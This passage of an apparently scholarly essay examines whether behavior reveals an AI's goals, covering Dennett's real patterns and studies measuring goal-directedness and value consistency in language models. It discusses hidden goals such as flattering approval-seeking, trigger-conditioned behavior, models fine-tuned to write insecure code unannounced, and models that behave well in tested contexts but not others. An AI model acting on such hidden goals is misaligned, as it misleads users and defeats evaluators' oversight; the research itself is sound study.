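On the coin agent's training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" were both short descriptions that fitted its behavior, so both were real patterns in that record. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, "go right" fitted much better. Dennett called a frame a window on a larger world of data, and a pattern can exist in the window but not in the rest. The philosopher Don Ross, quoted in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* (Champagne, 2013),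 dealt with this by requiring that a real pattern also be projectible. This means roughly that someone could use it to predict data beyond those already collected. The requirement is sensible, but the engineers can't tell from the record alone which of their patterns meets it.

The criterion also admits some odd goals. "It helps users unless they mention a certain town" takes only a few dozen more bits than "it helps users", and if nobody has mentioned the town, it fits the record just as well. McAllister (2011), in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, argues that any data set contains every possible pattern, each with some amount of noise, and that the amount doesn't affect whether the pattern is evidence of something in the world. By that reasoning, the chatbot's record is evidence of every goal anyone could describe, which would make it useless for predicting what the chatbot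 will do. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, says that critics who invent perverse patterns expect too much of a bare definition, which isn't supposed to rule particular patterns in or out. If so, the engineers need something besides the definition to decide which goal to rely on.

### All the goodness and none of the pain

Champagne quotes Jerry Fodor's complaint about Dennett that with instrumentalism "you get all the goodness and suffer none of the pain". The goodness is being able to predict people, and the pain would be having to show that they really have beliefs and goals. Dennett had given Fodor some grounds for the complaint. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, cite Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, even though people can't do without talking about them. Champagne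 reads *Real Patterns* as Dennett's attempt to answer the complaint.

Fodor thinks people are predictable because they have a clean pattern in their heads, which noise partly hides, just as Dennett's program made perfect bars and then added noise to them. Dennett responded with a second set of pictures. This time the program scattered black dots most thickly around five positions across the frame, without sharp edges. Then it repeatedly picked a strip three dots high at random and gave the whole strip the color of most of its dots. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared. The program had never contained a perfect bar code, so orderly behavior doesn't prove that its cause is equally orderly.

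Dennett admitted that a close look at the edges would show which process had made a picture, but thought it could be rational to ignore the difference. Whether it is rational depends on what the description is for. Two chatbots could behave alike on familiar prompts and quite differently on strange ones if one follows a clean rule with some noise and the other's apparent rule is the sum of many small habits.

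The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a stricter criterion. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, he argues that the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern in a physical system, the less real the pattern is likely to be. He measures this complexity by the length of the program needed to translate the system's states into the pattern. The article gives the example of a dead salmon in which researchers' measurements seemed to reveal brain activity.

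If a short program could read an estimate of the user's approval from the activity of a chatbot's network, it would be plausible that the network really tracks approval. But if the program had to list every conversation separately, most of the information about approval would come from the program rather than the network. Millhouse's criterion could therefore distinguish two networks with the same policy, which Dennett's can't do if the data include only outward behavior. Millhouse's criterion might not settle every dispute, because two rival interpretations could both be short.

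Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, defends Dennett by comparing beliefs to fluids. A small box of water contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and a full description of them takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Physicists can instead treat the water as a continuous fluid and describe how its density, pressure and temperature vary from place to place. On this view, the fluid is a real pattern in the behavior of the atoms.

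But Wallace is not satisfied with the word "real". If it means only that the pattern is useful to talk about, Dennett's view turns back into instrumentalism. Wallace answers that physicists can, under suitable conditions, derive the equations of fluid flow from the equations for atoms. He says that this derivation is mathematics, and that convenience affects only how people put the result into words. He tentatively suggests that the same goes for beliefs. Someone who says beliefs don't exist because they are only patterns would have to say the same about fluids, and even about atoms.

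Physicists have carried out large parts of the derivation for fluids, but nobody has derived from a chatbot's weights that it will behave like an agent with a particular goal. Such a derivation would have to state the conditions under which that description holds, which anyone worried about hidden goals would want to know.

### Was Dennett a behaviorist?

Belrose and Pope count Dennett as an ally, but he was a sharp critic of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behavior without mentioning beliefs or desires. Skinner's animals typically learned to press a bar for food in a bare box. Dennett argued that these experiments worked only because the box left the animal only one sensible thing to do. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and then someone moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned a series of bodily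 motions, it should take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but we would expect it to take a fifth step.

A follower of Skinner could say that the mouse had learned to produce an effect, pushing the bar down. Dennett therefore imagined training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, and then showing him an optical illusion that makes one line look longer than it is. The man will pick whatever he *believes* is longer, even when it isn't, so he can't have simply learned to pick whatever is longer.

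None of this shows that a goal is more than dispositions to behave. The fifth step is also behavior, and Dennett's complaint was that Skinner had described behavior in the wrong terms. If two systems would do the same things in every situation, the intentional stance works equally well on both, so Dennett's 1981 criterion gives no reason to ascribe different goals to them.

Dennett held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause, whereas Belrose and Pope deny that an AI's goal explains its behavior. In his example, a sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window would draw crowds more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning would matter more than the color of its letters. He also wanted psychologists to look for the mechanisms inside an animal that make it behave so sensibly. Calling the animal rational takes its intelligence for granted, and in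 1971 he compared this to a loan that a theorist has to repay by finding those mechanisms.

### From a useful description to a real agent

Interpretationism, the view that Dennett's work inspired, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when assuming that it has them explains its behavior well. This makes it fairly easy for a language model to have goals, because the system needs neither consciousness nor any particular inner structure. Even very simple creatures might qualify. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether models merely pass on what people have written. One difficulty for that idea is that models sometimes seem to refer to things in ways no earlier text did, which would be easy to explain if they had intentions of their own.

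List treats a useful description as evidence of agency, not as its definition. He compares this reasoning to that of physicists, who believe in gravity because assuming it exists explains how things move. This is a reasonable way to argue that a chatbot is an agent of some kind, but it doesn't help the two engineers, because the rival goals they propose explain the record equally well.

List's account of control over actions is more useful to the engineers. He says a mental state causes an action only if the person would not have acted that way without the state, and would have done the same with it in similar circumstances. When he raises his arm to vote yes in a committee, his intention to vote yes passes this test. The engineers could run a similar test by changing what the restaurant owner hopes to hear while keeping the facts about his business the same. If the chatbot's verdict on the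 business changed along with his hopes, this would be evidence that approval affects what it tells users, which 10,000 conversations had not shown.

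## The mouse and the cheese: measuring how well a goal fits behavior

By Dennett's 1981 criterion, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does. Reliability comes in degrees, but the criterion includes no scale for measuring it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) provides one by comparing two kinds of description. A device description lists how a system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step toward it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

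Their test system was a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. If it was a device, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in the cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of these, so there are 4²⁴ possible devices, or more than 10¹⁴. If it was an agent, it wanted one of the four balloons and sometimes slipped. Let M_d be the probability of the triangle's actual moves, averaged over all the devices, and M_g the same average over the agents. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

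P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, it looked like a device if agents had to keep one goal, but like an agent if they could occasionally switch goals.

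In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The calculation strongly favored a device, though Orseau and colleagues admit it is tempting to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls. The calculation could hardly have favored a goal, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons.

### Eighty percent left

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares each candidate goal with random choice instead of with devices. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid with cheese to one side. Suppose for now that the cheese is always on the left, and that the mouse goes left 80% of the time.

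The calculation starts with a candidate utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. Some mice are better than others at getting what they want, so MacDermott and colleagues construct a family of policies, one for each level of success that is possible. Each policy is as random as it can be at its level of success, so that it assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. With a single choice, the policies have the form

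π_β(left) = exp(β·U(left)) / [exp(β·U(left)) + exp(β·U(right))].

The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse is equally likely to go left or right, and as β grows, the probability that it goes left approaches 1. At β = ln 2, left has a weight of 2 and right has a weight of 1/2, so the mouse goes left with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8, which matches the real mouse's behavior.

The score is the improvement in prediction over random choice, using the member of the family that predicts best:

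MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where the maximum is over all the policies π^maxent in the family. D stands for each decision in turn, Pa_D for what the mouse can observe when it decides, and |dom(D)| for the number of options it has. E_π is the average over what the mouse really does. Our mouse makes one decision with two options, so in bits its score is

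0.8·log₂ 0.8 + 0.2·log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.72 + 1 = 0.28.

(The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always went left would score 1 bit, and one that went left half the time would score 0.

A score of 0.28 measures the evidence per choice, not the strength of the mouse's desire for cheese. One choice between two options can't provide much evidence, but over a hundred choices it adds up to about 28 bits. This means a record of 80 lefts and 20 rights is over 200 million times more probable for a mouse that goes left 80% of the time than for one that chooses by coin toss.

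### Goals with the same score

The prediction depends only on β times the difference U(left) − U(right). If the cheese were a thousand times more valuable, a smaller β would give the same policy. So every utility function that ranks left above right scores 0.28 bits.

A function that ranks right above left also scores 0.28 bits, because the family includes policies that do worse than chance (those with negative β). A mouse that hates cheese and is bad at avoiding it also goes left 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They mention that one could give a goal a minus sign if the system does worse at it than chance, so that the cheese-hating function would score −0.28. This convention is sensible, but it assumes that the mouse isn't systematically defeating itself, and Armstrong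 and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't confirm this from any policy.

The score also can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that likes being on the left if the cheese is always on the left. In the paper's own version of the example, the cheese is on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, wanting cheese still scores 0.28 bits, but wanting to be on the left scores 0 because the mouse ends up there only half the time. Langosco and colleagues made the same kind of change when they moved the coin.

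### A windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, and a wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. The researchers scored each policy against the grid's actual reward function. They also searched for the utility function that best fitted the policy, using a small neural network to represent the candidates.

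In one experiment, the researchers mixed random moves into the agent's behavior. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for the best function the search found fell from 26.1 to 0.09 (using natural logarithms). A measure of goal-directedness should fall as behavior becomes more random. But at 10%, the function the search found scored more than ten times higher than the reward the agent was pursuing. A likely reason is that the policies in the family seldom make serious mistakes, while this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on an assumption about how agents go wrong as well as on their goals.

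In the other experiment, the agents behaved perfectly and the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the actual reward dropped from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. More policies succeed when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming at it. The best function from the search scored between 32 and 36. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the true one. Anyone who took the highest-scoring function to be the agent's goal would have thought the goal was narrower than it was.

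MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. It requires running many policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be too slow for large environments. If candidate goals can concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its goal can always be described as doing what it does. For this reason, they think scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if it aims at something nobody thought to measure.

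The score also describes behavior only in the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system in altered environments might separate its true goals from those that were merely correlated with them. Chatbots A and B would also need to be scored in altered environments, because helping and pleasing get equal scores wherever they predict the same replies.

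Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measured goal-directedness without naming a candidate goal. Their score is how many times more likely a policy is to come from picking a reward function at random and finding a good policy for it than from picking a policy at random. If a classifier trained on many examples of both gives a 90% chance that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In small simulated environments, policies that kept moving to new states tended to score higher than policies that stayed put. The score depends on which reward functions can be picked, and a high score doesn't show which goal a system has.

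### Three altered grids

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments take MacDermott and colleagues' mouse and change its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin by removing the cheese. Every route is now equally good, so nobody can distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering about. They say the definition is therefore too permissive, because any agent would count as directed toward anything beyond its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If all policies earn the same utility, the family of policies used to predict the mouse's behavior contains only the random policy, which predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviors tie. But a score of zero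 means there is no evidence of the goal. The mouse might still run to cheese if there were any, which could be tested by putting some in the grid.

They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves the same as one that doesn't care, so the score is again zero if the only outcome that counts is ending up in the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that it depends on how one sets up the problem, and they are right that one could also count how soon the mouse gets there. Its route might then be evidence of a goal. But arriving quickly is a different goal from arriving, so a measure isn't flawed for giving them different scores.

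The problem is harder with two mice that are after the same cheese and can observe each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To choose its best move, each mouse has to consider what the other is thinking about it, and the work of solving such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment. It can still score the first mouse if the second mouse's policy is held fixed, but the score may no longer apply once the second mouse learns to respond. This is a serious practical limit, since AI systems deal with people and with one another. There may still be a fact about how well a goal predicts the first mouse, but finding it may take a lot of computation, and it may not stay true for long.

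### Cheese or mozzarella

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, mozzarella, or just to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether a system's goal includes that condition.

Some of these pairs are easy to separate. If a mouse has only encountered mozzarella, "cheese" and "mozzarella" get the same score, but a grid with mozzarella on one side and cheddar on the other would distinguish them. Other pairs differ only in situations that nobody can arrange, and some might predict the same behavior in every situation. The measure can only give the goals in these pairs equal scores. The objection shows that a high score doesn't single out one goal, but not that the scores are a matter of opinion. The cliff experiment shows that the top score may go to a goal that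 is too narrow.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments about what to count. This conclusion is similar to Rajcic and Søgaard's but reached by a different argument. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs some further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness. The reference frame includes that principle, as well as where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

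A measure can be relative and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and anyone who picks the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, once people agree on the candidate goals, the variables, the environment and the model of competence, they can calculate the mouse's 0.28 bits. The comparison is slightly too favorable to MEG, because physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for sets of candidate goals. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave an exact definition of frames to later work. Still, Rajcic and Søgaard establish that such measures gauge the fit between a system and someone's model of it. They are open to treating them as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

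Whichever word one prefers, a measure that depends on a list of candidate goals is a practical problem for someone worried about hidden goals. A program can search millions of utility functions, but only over variables that somebody chose to include. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch agents in realistic simulations, without defining goals. That avoids the list, but somebody still has to choose the situations, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that people may use AI in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

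### A key that opens nothing

Recent tests on language models mostly use simpler scores than MEG. Everitt and colleagues compared each model's performance with its own measured abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead reports how often OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose a best possible move toward a goal square on grids it received as text. It did so 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against rival explanations such as "go right", which would have explained the coin agent's behavior.

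The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

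"Reach the goal square" predicts most of these moves, and "reach the goal square, and take keys if they're nearby" would probably predict a few more. Someone who measured only how well the instructed goal fit the behavior would have treated the detours as errors. The researchers discovered the detours because they thought to test keys.

### The same mistake or a new one each time

A system that fails at its assigned goal may be pursuing another one, or it may be pursuing nothing in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these by giving models the same task at least 30 times. If a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, they count the error as bias, and if its answers scatter, they count it as variance. Their measure is

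error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and safety questions, though they didn't test every model on every task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

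They describe bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, but bias can have other causes. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times probably has a false belief about chemistry. Bias is also defined only relative to a target, which in these tests was the correct answer.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that the measure can also make a model look less coherent just because it is right more often. On multiple-choice questions, the measure is roughly the share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets (1/9)/(1/9) = 1, the worst possible score. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once gets (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125. When Graham and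 colleagues applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of one set of questions, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest, which undermines the finding about size. The flaw in the measure doesn't readily explain the finding about longer reasoning, because models tend to reason longer on harder questions, where being consistently wrong would lower the score.

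Graham and colleagues also ran a test that needs no target. They wrote 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into positions so that no speaker could sincerely hold two of them at once. Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic held an average of about 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow bad habits were much less consistent. One had learned to write insecure code without mentioning it, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts of itself. Another had learned to present itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

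Safety researchers use such fine-tuned models as stand-ins for an AI with a settled bad goal. On this evidence, they are poor stand-ins, since no single goal is likely to predict their answers well. The ordinary chat models' good results are weaker evidence, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, because developers had probably trained them on the kind of question where the right answer is obvious. The main test also repeated each question in the same words, so a model could pass it and still take one position in conversation and the opposite one while doing a task.

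## Language models that choose differently in different settings

If a goal is a set of dispositions, a language model that has one should choose consistently across many situations. Consistent answers to a question that is always worded the same way would not persuade a dispositionalist that the model has a goal. Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how consistent models' choices are across situations.

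### From choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model had to answer only "A" or "B" to show which outcome it would prefer. Because answers can vary from one run to the next, they asked each question about ten times and in both orders.

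They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model favors it. In their version, the utility of an outcome *x* is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and the model picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. To take made-up numbers, suppose that receiving a horse has a mean of 1, receiving a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, so the model should pick the horse with probability Φ(1), or 84%. A program adjusts all the means and variances until these probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible.

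The fit is good if the function also predicts choices that the program did not use. The function covers 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes with only 1,000 means and variances, so one that fits well captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit became steadily more accurate as models grew. The probability of cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell to below 1% in the largest models. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems.

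But the fit measures only how well a single ranking, with some noise, describes a model's answers. A model that always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would fit perfectly and have no cycles, though nobody would call that a value. Mazeika and colleagues have evidence against such a superficial rule. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same in seven languages and with different phrasing, typing errors and option labels. The largest models also named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

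Some models picked "A" whichever outcome was listed first, so they chose each outcome once. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference. Treating such answers as 50–50 improved the predictions, which supports their interpretation. But it also hides one kind of inconsistency before anyone measures how consistent the model is.

### Improved outcomes and real tasks

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. After checks, they had 100 sets of seven versions. Each model they tested chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version of an outcome less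 often than a worse one.

GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the comparisons when it answered immediately and in 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply rise with size. The standard is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, but an outcome that always wins or always loses passes automatically.

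Choosing between descriptions is also very different from acting. So in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers start on whatever task they chose. The paper defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose, which is what a dispositionalist would look for. It found, as Mazeika and colleagues had, that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

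One of their results concerns the kind of goal that chatbot B may have. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On a rating scale like the one for chess players, this feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. However, the models themselves had labeled the questions, and agreed only moderately on the labels. The restaurant owner's chatbot also can't pick a different question, so we can't infer from this result whether it would lie to him.

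*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. If a model wants an outcome, one might expect it to work harder when success would bring that outcome about, but a model already doing its best could not have improved. Everitt and colleagues' tower tests suggest, though, that models don't always do their best.

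### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task a model was doing when it chose between two outcomes: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or no task. The model could reason briefly before answering. The researchers tested five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected over 1.2 million choices about 50 outcomes and 15 countries.

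The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another gives an exchange rate between, say, lives and money. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

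Some of the changes matter to safety researchers. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three settings. An average correlation can hide such changes because extreme outcomes, such as nuclear war, keep their places in the ranking in every setting.

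Chance and wording don't explain all of these differences. When Llama-3.3-70B compared countries, changing the job made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picked its words. But Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. In the second case, the model would be like a ghostwriter, who may write different opinions for a newspaper and a vlogger without changing her own.

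### "It depends"

How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on the answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. They compared the resulting ranking of 16 values with a ranking based on each model's choices in 3,000 imagined dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

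This suggests that forced answers had mixed real priorities with arbitrary ones. When the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave almost no other kind, so these lower correlations may be based on very few choices. They are better evidence that a model has no settled order of values than that it acts against its values.

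*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compares the values that models express in short and long answers. Nair and Wang gave models from five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The models either just picked an action or wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values they considered most important. The values behind the short answers correlated only weakly with those that came first in the long ones. None of the models had more than 10 billion weights, so larger models may be more consistent.

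Even in a single kind of task, a model's choices can be more orderly than its account of them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. In one task the model had to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients would keep taking it. The researchers fitted the formula

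log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f,

where *p* is the probability of choosing drug A, d_f is A's lead over B on feature *f*, and β_f is the weight of that feature. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1, safety has a weight of 0.6 and β₀ is 0. If A is one step better on efficacy, one step worse on safety and otherwise equal, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the model should choose A about 60% of the time.

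Across this task and two similar ones, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of new choices. But the feature that a model named as most important contributed most to the predicted choice in only 61.0% of cases. In 314 cases where the two features differed, the researchers hid one at a time. Hiding the feature with the largest predicted contribution changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the feature the model had named. The fitted weights were therefore a better guide to what mattered than the models' own reports, at least in these artificial choices between two options.

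### No goal, many goals or one

A ranking fitted to some of a language model's choices predicts its other choices fairly well, and a change of job matters more than a change of wording. One might expect neither result if language models had no goals at all. Someone could still reply that giving predictable answers about an outcome is different from trying to bring it about, and the weak effects on task performance give this reply some support. A model also plausibly has no preference between particular outcomes when it answers "it depends", or when it picks "A" whatever A is.

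Perhaps a model instead has many goals, each tied to a context. Each setting should then produce the same ranking every time it recurs. Trhlik and colleagues found some such regularities. For example, all five models were more favorable to countries of the Global South, such as Kenya and Peru, in vlog scripts than they were on average. But rankings with a correlation of 0.96 are mostly the same, so the goals could differ only in detail. This explanation also becomes empty if it allows too many contexts, because a separate goal for every prompt would fit any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner likewise fits any policy when it is paired with a reward for whatever the policy already does.

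A single goal could also produce different choices in different contexts. If a chatbot's goal is to win approval, its Reddit posts should lean toward what Reddit users like, and its choices should change again if a user mentions that these readers have unusual tastes. Testing this could help distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about its audience. The models' avoidance of unwelcome truths is equally consistent with a goal of winning approval and a reluctance to hurt people.

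The reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found are harder to explain by a single goal. The only change was that one outcome got better, so a goal that takes account of context gives a model no obvious reason to choose that outcome less often. Poor reasoning could explain some of the reversals, since models that had time to reason made fewer of them. But some remained, and one can make any goal fit a model's choices by assuming enough mistakes. The evidence best fits a rough ranking that holds across most settings, with finer preferences that depend on the setting or are so weak that they change when the question is asked differently.

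This inconsistency makes a long-term hidden plan less likely, because a system needs a fairly stable aim to pursue the same plan across conversations. But the system may still be unsafe, since a model that behaves well in news articles and badly in school essays could pass every test that involves only news articles. A model with one stable wish for approval would be more predictable, but only to someone who had identified the wish.

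### Having a goal in part

People are inconsistent too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred a program that would certainly save 200 people to a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. When the same program was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die, most preferred the gamble. Nobody concludes that these people didn't want to save lives. They would surely have chosen to save 300 people over 200. The wording mattered because the program and the gamble were so close.

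The comparison supports ascribing broad preferences to language models, but people can correct their inconsistencies in a way that a model may not be able to. Someone who defends opposite views in an essay and on Reddit can remember both, and a friend can ask him to explain the conflict. A chatbot can't notice such a conflict if it has no access to its other conversations.

A dispositionalist can say that a system partly has a goal. Schwitzgebel allowed for people who only partly match the stereotype of a belief, and Freedman and Toni draw on his work when they ascribe a weak, local kind of belief to their models. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a similar approach to desire, which lists eight typical features, such as acting to bring something about and paying attention to news about it, and requires a system to have only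 "enough" of them. A model that chooses drugs mainly for their efficacy, but names safety as its reason, has some of the dispositions of someone who cares about efficacy.

Two chatbots can both "partly" have the goal of winning approval, though, and still behave very differently. One might have a slight tendency to flatter in every conversation, and the other might flatter shamelessly in one conversation out of ten. The restaurant owner needs to know which conversations trigger the flattery.

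### Why research on internals needs behavior

Researchers might hope to avoid this variation by finding the goal inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar with probes, which are small separate models, trained here to predict the utility of an outcome from the network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the function fitted to the model's choices.

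Friedman and Duede argue that such findings can't replace the study of behavior in varied contexts. A probe learns whatever correlates with the labels in its training data. One that seems to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe. Some early truth probes, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". A probe for utility might likewise detect how good an outcome sounds to most people.

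Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. A state that carries the information "innocent" and guides what she says could be either a belief or an acceptance. One can find out which only by changing the evidence or the practical stakes and seeing whether she still relies on it, because acceptance varies with the stakes in a way that belief shouldn't. They conclude that researchers can't identify a state inside a language model without varying the conditions in a similar way.

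They also borrow a case from neuroscience. Researchers had studied how electric fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. The researchers realized that prey produces a much narrower signal only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

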